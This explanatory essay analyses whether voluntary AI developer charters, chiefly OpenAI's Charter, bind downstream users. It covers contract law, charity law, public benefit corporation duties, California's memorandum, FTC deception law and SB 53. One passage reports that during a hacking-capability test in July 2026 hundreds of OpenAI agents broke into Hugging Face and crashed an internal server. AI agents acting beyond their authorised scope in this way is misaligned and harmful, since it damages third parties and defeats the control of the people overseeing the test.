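# Whether voluntary AI developer charters can bind downstream users of research results

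## What a developer charter promises, and who is downstream of it

An AI developer's charter is a published statement of the principles the developer intends to follow. In it, the developer usually promises that its work will benefit people, or at least not harm them. The best-known example is the OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, when OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT, was a nonprofit research laboratory.

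The party that makes such a promise is often not the one that makes the eventual product, which raises the question of whether the promise can bind anyone else. A laboratory's research results include papers, methods, code, the numerical parameters of trained models (their "weights"), and models that customers reach over a network. Someone else may then productise a result, that is, turn it into something people buy or use. This could be a business partner, a reseller, a firm that builds an application on top of a model, a firm that trains the model further, or a stranger who has read the paper. All of them are downstream users, as are the people who use the finished product.

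OpenAI made the promise to humanity, but under a 2019 deal Microsoft was going to do a good part of the selling. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and Fortune (2019) reported that it would also become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

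### The Charter clause by clause

The Charter consists of a preamble and four short sections. In the preamble, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI intends to try to build AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". In the preamble, OpenAI mentions other builders only as people it might help, and sets no conditions on what they do with the help.

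The OpenAI Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits matters most for downstream use. OpenAI commits to "use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that everyone benefits, and to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity" or that concentrate power unduly. Only the second commitment covers present-day AI as well as AGI. Both describe OpenAI's own conduct, and the first doesn't require OpenAI to acquire any influence. If OpenAI publishes a method and keeps no say over who applies it, it has no influence to use and keeps the first commitment without doing anything.

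"Avoid enabling" is stronger, since OpenAI could breach it by supplying the wrong customer. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own conduct. A company that uses an OpenAI result to harm people has not broken the Charter, though OpenAI may have. The Charter also leaves unclear how much OpenAI has to avoid. On a narrow reading, OpenAI must not help someone it knows is planning harm. A wide reading would forbid releasing anything that a stranger could foreseeably use to cause harm, which would rule out publishing most general-purpose research. The narrow reading probably fits the text better, since the Charter endorses publishing elsewhere, but it has no definition that would settle the question.

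In the same section, OpenAI writes, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another's interests ahead of one's own, as a trustee must. OpenAI adds that it expects to need substantial resources and will work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. OpenAI's duty to humanity, whatever legal force it might have, does not bind its customers.

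Under the heading of long-term safety, OpenAI commits to doing the research that safe AGI requires and to "driving the broad adoption of such research" throughout the field. This is the closest the Charter comes to changing what others do, and OpenAI claims no power to make them adopt anything. OpenAI also makes a promise that commentators call "stop-and-assist", because it worries about a late race to AGI that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI apparently expected that even its most cooperative promise would create no definite obligations on either side until the other project agreed to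 them.

OpenAI wrote in its charter's section on technical leadership that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. In a letter to California's Attorney General about its corporate restructuring, OpenAI (2025) quoted this clause alongside the mission, just before explaining why it had needed significant funding. A developer that interprets its own charter can use it to support growth as readily as restraint.

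Only the last section, on cooperation, covers releasing research results. In it, OpenAI commits to providing "public goods", which in 2018 included publishing most of its research, and expects safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing later. The section sets no terms for the people who receive the research, and the only control it mentions is publishing less.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described the Charter's scope in the same way at the time. He told a US House subcommittee that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission and the broader community" (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018).

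The Charter's promise arguably extends further. If OpenAI can supply a certain partner without enabling harm only when the partner accepts restrictions, then OpenAI must ask for those restrictions to keep its promise. That argument seems right, but it only makes the Charter a reason for OpenAI to write a contract. The partner's duties would come from the contract.

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake (OpenAI, 2019). According to the cover sheet of the partnership agreement, which OpenAI quoted in its 2020 tax filing, the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors therefore accepted that OpenAI might put its principles ahead of their returns, but nothing in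 the terms OpenAI made public committed them to following those principles in their own businesses.

### The Charter since April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but omits the stop-and-assist promise and the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity, and does not mention the Charter. The closest Altman comes to the old promise is to say he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further, but he does not specify what would trigger this or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compared the two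 texts and found that AGI, the centre of the 2018 document, had become one part of a wider rollout of AI.

The 2018 text barely mentions users, but they have a large place in the new one. Altman mostly offers them freedom, "very broad latitude in how they use our services", within limits that OpenAI will relax as evidence comes in. He makes OpenAI responsible for minimising harm. Under adaptability, he says that OpenAI may change the principles and promises that it will be transparent when it does. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* adds that the list also serves as a rationale for some of the company's more unusual commercial moves.

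It is unclear from OpenAI's own pages whether the new principles replaced the Charter. The company's website still carried the OpenAI Charter, including the stop-and-assist promise, in late June 2026, two months after the principles appeared. But in a policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and did not mention the Charter. OpenAI has also committed to publishing the Charter in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In September 2026 a group of critics still treated the Charter as in force. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) asks OpenAI to confirm that it remains committed to stop-and-assist and to describe what it has done to prepare. Leaving the Charter out of the agenda did not repeal it, so the promise probably still stands, but OpenAI now presents the five April principles as the ones that guide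 its work.

OpenAI's later statement *People must remain in control of the future*, like the Charter, is worded as the company's own commitment. OpenAI declares that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and calls this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Other laboratories may decline that invitation. In the same text, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors work to comparable standards.

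### Documents that resemble a charter

American lawyers often use "charter" to mean a certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company, which has little in common with a developer charter. OpenAI, Inc. filed its certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015, more than two years before it published the Charter. The agreement with the California Attorney General uses the word in both senses, with "OpenAI Charter" for the statement of principles and "PBC Delaware charter" for the certificate of OpenAI's for-profit company. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.) A company must follow a procedure set by state law to amend its certificate, but it can ordinarily rewrite a statement of principles by editing a web page.

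The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings is also separate from the Charter. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the version released in November 2025 no longer included the word "safely". The Charter still refers to "safe and beneficial AGI".

A safety framework is a developer's procedure for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they need. OpenAI's main one is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced models, and with the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework weaker, but notes that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for not following it. Altman said in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that the industry's older frameworks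 had focused mainly on deploying finished models. A safety framework resembles a charter in that the developer writes rules for itself, but unlike a charter, it is specific enough for an outsider to check, at least in part.

A usage policy, by contrast, applies to customers. It lists forbidden uses, and the developer makes the list part of its contract with them. In a reply that Amnesty International put online, OpenAI (2026) said that it prohibits using its services to facilitate illegal activity, including mass domestic surveillance, and that the restrictions "apply to users and deployments of OpenAI services". They therefore don't cover a person who writes new code from a published paper, because that person is not using a service.

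A licence is permission from the owner of a right, usually copyright, to do something the right would otherwise forbid, such as copying code or weights. A use-restricted licence permits the copying but forbids named uses. A developer can therefore use licences and usage policies to restate a charter's promise as a duty for somebody else.

### Three senses of "bind"

"Binding" can mean different things. A promise legally binds a person if a court can order that person to keep it or to pay for breaking it. This requires a claimant with a right to sue and a rule that makes the promise enforceable against that person.

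A promise binds in the technical sense if the technology prevents the breach. A hosted model may refuse a request, or the developer may close the customer's account. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in its reply, separating "policy-level restrictions" on commercial users from "model-level safeguards". It described the safeguards as reducing the risk of serious harm. That description is accurate, because technical prevention comes in degrees and a determined user may get round it.

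A promise binds in the reputational sense if a developer can break it, perhaps lawfully, but would risk losing employees and customers and attracting legislators' attention. Clark relied heavily on this mechanism in 2018. He argued that traditional control regimes do not seem to apply to AI because it is software that spreads widely, runs on standard hardware and is developed by people all over the world. His remedy was to change the norms by which developers work. As evidence, he cited research exposing bias in AI systems, which had usually led the operators to make substantive changes.

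That evidence concerns organisations that public criticism embarrasses. It applies poorly to a firm whose customers want what the critics object to. Concern for reputation also mainly constrains the party that made the promise, and a downstream user has usually made no promise to the public.

The same promise by a company can be binding in one of the three senses but not another. In 2019 OpenAI described itself as committed to its mission "legally and personally", and it could have been committed in either of these ways without the other.

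### One vendor, four routes

Suppose a laboratory pledges in its charter that its work will not serve mass surveillance. A vendor sells governments a system that tracks people across cameras and phones and summarises what they write, and it wants to build the next version on the laboratory's results. The laboratory cannot avoid the problem by choosing harmless topics because, as Clark told Congress, the technology that diagnoses tumours from x-rays can also help train systems that surveil people. The vendor has four ways to build on the laboratory's results.

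| Route | What the vendor obtains | Whom the vendor deals with | What the laboratory keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Partner's licence | A product or model from a company that holds rights in the laboratory's technology | The partner | Its own contract with the partner |
| (b) Hosted model | Answers over a network | The laboratory, or a reseller | The weights, and the power to cut off access |
| (c) Open weights | A copy of the model on its own machines | Possibly nobody, beyond a download page | Any rights in the weights, and any licence terms |
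| (d) Published paper | A description of a method | Nobody | Very little, unless it holds a patent |

The laboratory's control over the vendor does not necessarily weaken from the top of the list to the bottom. If a partner runs the model on its own computers and knows its own customers, the laboratory could see less of what the vendor does under (a) than under (b).

A pledge about "our work" covers all four routes, including the paper, whereas OpenAI's actual rule is about services, so the hosted model is the only route it clearly covers. Because OpenAI lists mass domestic surveillance among illegal activities, a vendor whose programme is lawful where it operates might also argue that the rule does not apply to it. The example sets that dispute aside and takes it as given that the vendor's system is mass surveillance on any reasonable definition, that the laboratory meant its pledge sincerely,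 and that the vendor never agreed to it.

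## What binds a developer to its own charter

Suppose the laboratory in the example goes back on its pledge and sells the surveillance vendor a model directly. The vendor has promised nothing, so any complaint has to be against the laboratory. If nobody can hold the laboratory to its pledge, it has little reason to make its customers promise anything. Those who might try to enforce the pledge are people who have a contract with the laboratory, the attorney general who supervises it if it is a charity, its shareholders, and the agencies that police misleading statements.

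### Contract and promissory estoppel

A contract requires an agreement in which each side gives or promises something in return. A charter on a website usually does not meet this requirement. OpenAI addressed its Charter to humanity, and nobody paid for the promise or accepted any terms. People tracked by the vendor's system would have no contract with the laboratory to enforce.

Investors and employees are better placed to enforce the Charter, because those who joined OpenAI's for-profit arm signed agreements that put it first. An investor could in principle have sued on that term, but probably had little reason to, since the company would usually have breached it by pursuing profits that investors would share. A successful claimant would normally recover only their own loss, because courts seldom order a company to carry out a contract when compensation is adequate.

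Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, American courts enforce some promises even though nothing was given in return. A claimant must show that the developer made a clear promise and should have expected people to rely on it, that the claimant relied on it, and that injustice would follow if the court did not enforce it. An engineer who turned down better pay elsewhere because the developer had pledged to stay out of mass surveillance could show reliance, and might recover what that decision cost her. A court would be unlikely to cancel the vendor's contract at her request. Her claim would be weaker in England, where the doctrine generally works only as a defence.

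The wording of OpenAI's charter makes such a claim harder. "Avoid enabling" doesn't specify which sales it rules out, and the stop-and-assist commitment is close to an agreement to agree, which courts are reluctant to enforce.

### Charity law

OpenAI, Inc. is a charity, so humanity has something close to a representative in court. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's Attorney General also supervises charities, including out-of-state ones that do business or hold assets in California.

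Private citizens mostly cannot bring such a case themselves. California sometimes lets one sue in the state's name as a "relator", but it denied Elon Musk that status in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

An attorney general would have to prove that the nonprofit's directors neglected its charitable purpose or let its assets be used for something else. The certificate of incorporation sets that purpose. The interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, read out the 2020 version. Its stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the corporation may also support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. The clause does not mention customers' harmful uses or assisting a rival. An attorney general could still use the Charter as evidence of what the purpose means. In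 Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's critics cited the Charter this way to show that OpenAI had put competitive and financial goals second.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sought drastic remedies against OpenAI. They asked California's Attorney General to block its restructuring, have its charitable assets valued, and hand them to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers replied that those assets consisted mainly of the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit arm, which it had received at fair value, and that nobody had diverted them. The lawyers also pointed out that two of the cases the petitioners cited involved charities alleged to have improperly transferred assets to their own members.

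If the valuation was sound, that reply answers a complaint about missing property, but not a complaint that OpenAI kept its property and used it to enable harm, which is what a breach of the Charter would look like. An attorney general who brought the second complaint, however, would be challenging the directors' judgment about how to benefit humanity, and courts usually give directors considerable discretion.

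The Charter had a firmer place in this arrangement until October 2025. As Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a letter to the two attorneys general that May, the nonprofit completely managed the for-profit company, and the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit. Since the company's own agreement put the Charter ahead of profit, the attorneys general could examine whether almost any commercial decision was faithful to the Charter. OpenAI then turned the company into a PBC with its own board, which ended the nonprofit's day-to-day control and therefore much of the attorneys general's oversight.

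### The duties of a PBC's directors

By default, the directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the company's stated public benefit, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the financial interests of shareholders. This duty is hard to breach because, under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy it if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that accepted the surveillance vendor's money after weighing it against the public benefit might well have met that standard.

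Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over that decision. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2 per cent stake would cost about $17 billion. Not For Private Gain called the obligation toothless in practice and knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's mission, more than a decade after Delaware created the form.

The ownership requirement would be easier to meet if OpenAI listed its shares, as its finance chief has told employees it will do in 2027 or sooner. The Delaware statute lets shareholders of a listed company sue if they hold shares worth $2 million, where that is less than 2 per cent of the company. A foundation or a few wealthy critics could afford that. They would still have to show that the directors failed to balance competing interests at all or did so irrationally, and they could expect at most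 an order directed at the board.

### The agreement with California

California and Delaware changed some of these defaults before they let the restructuring go ahead. The memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 has two parties, the California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit. The PBC is not a party in its own right, so under the memorandum's wording the nonprofit is responsible for what "the PBC will" do.

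In paragraph 4, OpenAI agrees that the PBC will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The obligation is in the word "publish". The rest of the sentence closely follows the Charter's introduction, where OpenAI says the Charter describes "the principles we use". On a narrow reading, the PBC keeps the promise by keeping the Charter online.

OpenAI's critics interpret it more broadly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the attorneys general required the PBC to adopt the Charter as its principles. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview goes further and describes the Charter, including its stop-and-assist commitment, as still binding. Delaware officials have given this reading some support. The state's Department of Justice summarised OpenAI's commitment as including the PBC "using the principles"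 in the Charter, and a lawyer in the Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

The main difficulty, as the critics acknowledged in Not For Private Gain, is that OpenAI would have to put the stop-and-assist promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding on the PBC. OpenAI has not done so. When the same coalition reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, it listed the commitment as one to publish the Charter and marked OpenAI compliant because the text was still online.

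The narrow reading probably better predicts what a court would order. "Will use" may still matter, because the Attorney General relied on OpenAI's statements when he accepted the restructuring. If the PBC openly ran itself on principles that contradicted the Charter, he could argue that one of those statements had been false. The five principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 make this argument less hypothetical, though omitting a promise does not contradict it. Even a court that accepted the wide reading would have to decide what using the Charter's general principles requires in a particular case.

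Paragraph 8 has more force. It concerns a clause in the PBC's certificate that requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". For those decisions, the clause replaces the default duty to balance competing interests. But it refers to the mission, not the Charter, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. A board might treat a sale to the surveillance vendor as an ordinary commercial matter with human-rights consequences, in which case it could go back to balancing those interests.

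Paragraphs 9 and 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit and the PBC agree to sign a contract that gives this committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must give the contract to the Attorney General but has not made it public.

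The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is the best public evidence that anyone inside OpenAI can delay a product on safety grounds, though he did not say which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

Under paragraph 24, the parties take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine, so the Attorney General would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to do what it agreed. Whitmer, who also helped write Not For Private Gain's statements, considers this a real gain because an attorney general can now sue over a specific broken term without having to prove a general breach of charitable duty. The agreement does not give members of the public that right.

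None of these paragraphs places a duty on a customer or partner, and under paragraph 23 the terms apply only to the parties. The committee could perhaps affect customers indirectly. If it told the PBC to withhold a model from surveillance firms, or to sell it only to buyers who agreed to do no surveillance, the PBC would have to comply. The buyer's duty would come from the contract of sale. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, which would show whether the committee looks at customers.

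### The first year's reviews

The compliance reviews published so far come from advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more because it had no contrary evidence. It rated OpenAI potentially non-compliant on three: basing safety decisions only on the mission, providing resources for the nonprofit, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

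The coalition's doubts about safety decisions rest mainly on an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain infers that the attack could have been foreseen and avoided, and asks whether the PBC was considering only the mission.

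The chronology is damaging, but it does not establish a breach of paragraph 8. That paragraph governs what directors consider, so a board could comply by thinking only of the mission and still supervise its staff badly. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would need minutes, messages or testimony showing that money influenced a decision. He has the means to look for such evidence, and his office has announced an investigation of the incident. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its own inquiry, and in August it promised new safeguards and slowed some of its training.

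The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared in October, is harsher. Its governance grade is that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". OpenAI had to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. This matters for every power the nonprofit holds over the PBC, because the same people would mostly be on both sides of a disagreement.

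Two of the report card's criticisms go beyond the documents. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the PBC to supply the personnel and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. It does not mention the safety committee, yet the report card faults the nonprofit for possibly failing to staff that committee as the memorandum requires. In paragraph 3, OpenAI agreed to keep the mission as stated in the certificate of incorporation, but the report card treats the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's tax filings, which Gioino reported, as a change to the nonprofit's mission.

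### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use it against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC must show that the company made a claim likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect what they chose or did. It does not have to show that anyone made a contract or paid for the promise.

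In July 2023, seven AI companies made safety commitments at the White House. Days later, a law firm's commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), pointed out that the FTC has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful drafting does not always protect a company. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers under their own laws.

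The argument works best for claims that someone can check. If a developer says that outsiders test each of its models before release, and they don't, the claim is false. A promise to "avoid enabling uses of AI" that harm humanity is much harder to prove false, and the FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A person choosing a chatbot might care whether the company tests its product. It's less clear that many people would choose differently because of a promise about sales to governments, though a well-publicised pledge against surveillance could be an exception.

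Private individuals cannot sue under section 5. The FTC usually obtains an order that the company stop misleading people, and most of its privacy cases have ended in settlements. Larger penalties tend to come when a company breaks such an order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 after the FTC charged it with misrepresenting its privacy practices to Safari users, in breach of an earlier settlement.

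Regulators have begun to use these powers on AI developers. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged deceptive practices. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC served formal demands for documents on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, asking about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Such a demand opens an inquiry and is not a finding that anyone lied. This law does not make the surveillance vendor liable for the laboratory's pledge, because the vendor never made the claim.

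### How well companies kept the White House commitments

The commitments of July 2023 are the best test so far of how AI companies treat promises that no one is assigned to enforce. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments were to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to large social problems.

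The text leaves out much of what matters for downstream use. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that companies promised to release weights "only when intended" but did not explain how they would decide. The companies also did not say how safety test results would affect a decision to deploy, so a company could find a serious danger in testing and still release the model without clearly breaking its word.

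*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76 per cent of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

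The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92 per cent, but many earned those points by default because they made no models that produce sound or images.

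A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. A firm may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A high score can overstate compliance, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell which steps companies would have taken without the commitments.

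The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about behaviour. Nearly 18 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the 16 had promised. The researchers attribute much of this to vague drafting and the lack of a monitoring system. They also object that firms with very different roles signed the same text, so companies that largely do not develop models promised to protect model weights. They recommend writing commitments for a particular layer of the supply chain and specifying in advance what evidence would show compliance. Drafters would have to do the same for a charter meant to cover application builders as well as laboratories.

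### Laws that enforce a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with part of this problem. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Attorney General brings the case and must prove only that the developer departed from its framework, not that it misled a consumer or that anyone relied on its promise.

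The European Union reaches a similar result in a different way. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet duties the EU's AI Act imposes whether or not they sign.

Under such a law, a developer chooses much of the rule that the state will enforce against it, so it has a reason to choose a lenient one. Not For Private Gain makes this complaint about the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document for both regimes, and lists four ways it falls short of the Preparedness Framework.

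| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety advisers | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent assignment |
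| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

On this comparison, OpenAI exposed itself to penalties only for the less demanding set of promises. The coalition concludes that OpenAI's commitment to the rest is doubtful. That is an inference about motive. A less suspicious explanation is that a company writing a document for a particular statute will often cover only what the statute covers. OpenAI has also continued to apply the older framework. In August 2026, it paused some work on its model Astra because Astra might have reached the critical level in hacking.

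The incentive exists whatever OpenAI's motive was. Even so, the law may not make things worse, because the alternative to a weak enforceable promise may be a strong promise that nobody can enforce. A legislature could keep promises enforceable and reduce the incentive by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the company wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to call for shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53.

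Even a specific framework leaves room for argument about whether a developer has followed it. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim. SB 53 would also not apply to the surveillance vendor's conduct unless the laboratory's framework covered how customers behave, and even then the laboratory, not the vendor, would pay the penalty.

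### The power to amend

A developer can also escape a promise by changing it, and how easily depends on where it put the promise. The memorandum with California is the hardest to change, since neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The PBC's mission is the next hardest. To amend the article of its certificate that states the mission, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

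These protections have three weaknesses. The nonprofit's right of approval lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give those shares up. The notice period gives the Attorney General time to examine a change and challenge it in court, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. Because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, most of the people approving an amendment would have helped to propose it.

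A framework is easier to revise, because under SB 53 a developer can change it without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore openly delete an inconvenient commitment and owe no penalty for later acting against it. Having to give reasons mostly exposes the developer to reputational harm.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows that a developer can also weaken a promise by leaving its text unchanged. The company had said it would review the framework at least once a year and add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached that level. In September 2026 it classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity. The framework still dated from April 2025 and contained no such safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the text, and it did apply protective measures to Astra,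 including isolated testing and tighter network access. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures, which the framework was supposed to settle in advance. The objection seems fair, even if the measures were good, because a company that picks its safeguards after building the model can take their cost into account.

The Charter has the least protection. The memorandum's approval and notice clauses cover the PBC's mission, certificate and governance guidelines, but not the Charter. Paragraph 4 refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address OpenAI controls, and gives no date. If OpenAI removed the stop-and-assist promise from that page, California's Attorney General would have to argue that "as published" meant as published in October 2025.

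## Why a promise does not bind those who never made it

California's Attorney General can hold OpenAI to some of what it agreed, but nothing in that agreement applies to the surveillance vendor. A court would need a separate legal reason to hold the vendor to the laboratory's pledge. The argument that a charter does not provide one runs as follows:

1. A person has a legal duty to respect a restriction only if they agreed to it, if someone else holds a property right in the thing they are using, or if a rule of public law imposes the duty. "Public law" here means any rule that legislators or courts apply to people whether or not they agree.
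2. A charter alone is not an agreement by the downstream user, gives nobody a property right and is not a law.
3. So a charter alone does not bind a downstream user.

"Public law" in this wide sense includes the duties that courts impose on everyone, such as the duty not to defraud people, so it is hard to think of a legal duty that the first premise doesn't cover. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a charter can provide any of the three grounds.

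Courts sometimes infer agreement from conduct. If the laboratory's download page said that anyone who continued accepted the pledge as a condition, and the vendor clicked through, the vendor would probably have made a contract. But a charter posted elsewhere on the website places no conditions on its readers. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to hold people to terms they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. Unlike those people, a vendor that had read the whole charter would have known what it said, but the charter described only what the laboratory intended to do.

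The laboratory may own a copyright or a patent, but it would own them even without a charter. No legislature has enacted OpenAI's Charter, so it does not bind downstream users as a statute would.

The hard case is one where the vendor knew about the charter. In a few situations, courts have made people respect a promise they never made because they knew about it.

### Privity and third-party beneficiaries

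Privity is the rule that a contract places duties only on those who agreed to it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied a strict version in *Dunlop v Selfridge* (1915). Dunlop sold tyres to a dealer, Dew, which promised not to sell below Dunlop's list prices and to get the same promise from the traders it supplied. Selfridge, a department store, gave Dew that promise and agreed to pay Dunlop £5 for each tyre it sold below those prices. When Selfridge broke the agreement, Dunlop sued and lost, because it had no contract with Selfridge and had given Selfridge nothing in return for the promise. Dunlop had used what software companies now call a flow-down clause, a term that requires a customer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers.

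Competition law aside, Dunlop might win today, because some outsiders can now enforce contracts made for their benefit. American courts have allowed this since *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), and the British Parliament passed a similar rule for England in 1999. In the United States, the outsider must show that the parties intended to benefit them. Someone who would merely benefit if the parties kept their promises is an "incidental" beneficiary and cannot sue.

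But Selfridge had made a promise. The reforms let more people enforce a promise but did not bind more people to keep it. It makes sense to treat rights and duties differently, because an outsider can ignore an unwanted right, but if two people could place a duty on a third by agreeing between themselves, nobody could be sure what they owed. The nearest thing to an exception is that someone who claims a benefit under a contract must accept the limits on that benefit. American courts, for example, sometimes hold such a claimant to the contract's arbitration clause. The surveillance vendor claims no benefit under the laboratory's charter, so this rule does not bind it.

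Members of the public might argue that they are intended beneficiaries of the agreements in which OpenAI's early investors put the Charter first. A court would probably consider them incidental beneficiaries, since American judges are reluctant to let the public enforce a private contract. Even if the argument succeeded, they would have a claim only against the parties to those agreements, not against the vendor.

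### Restrictions that run with land

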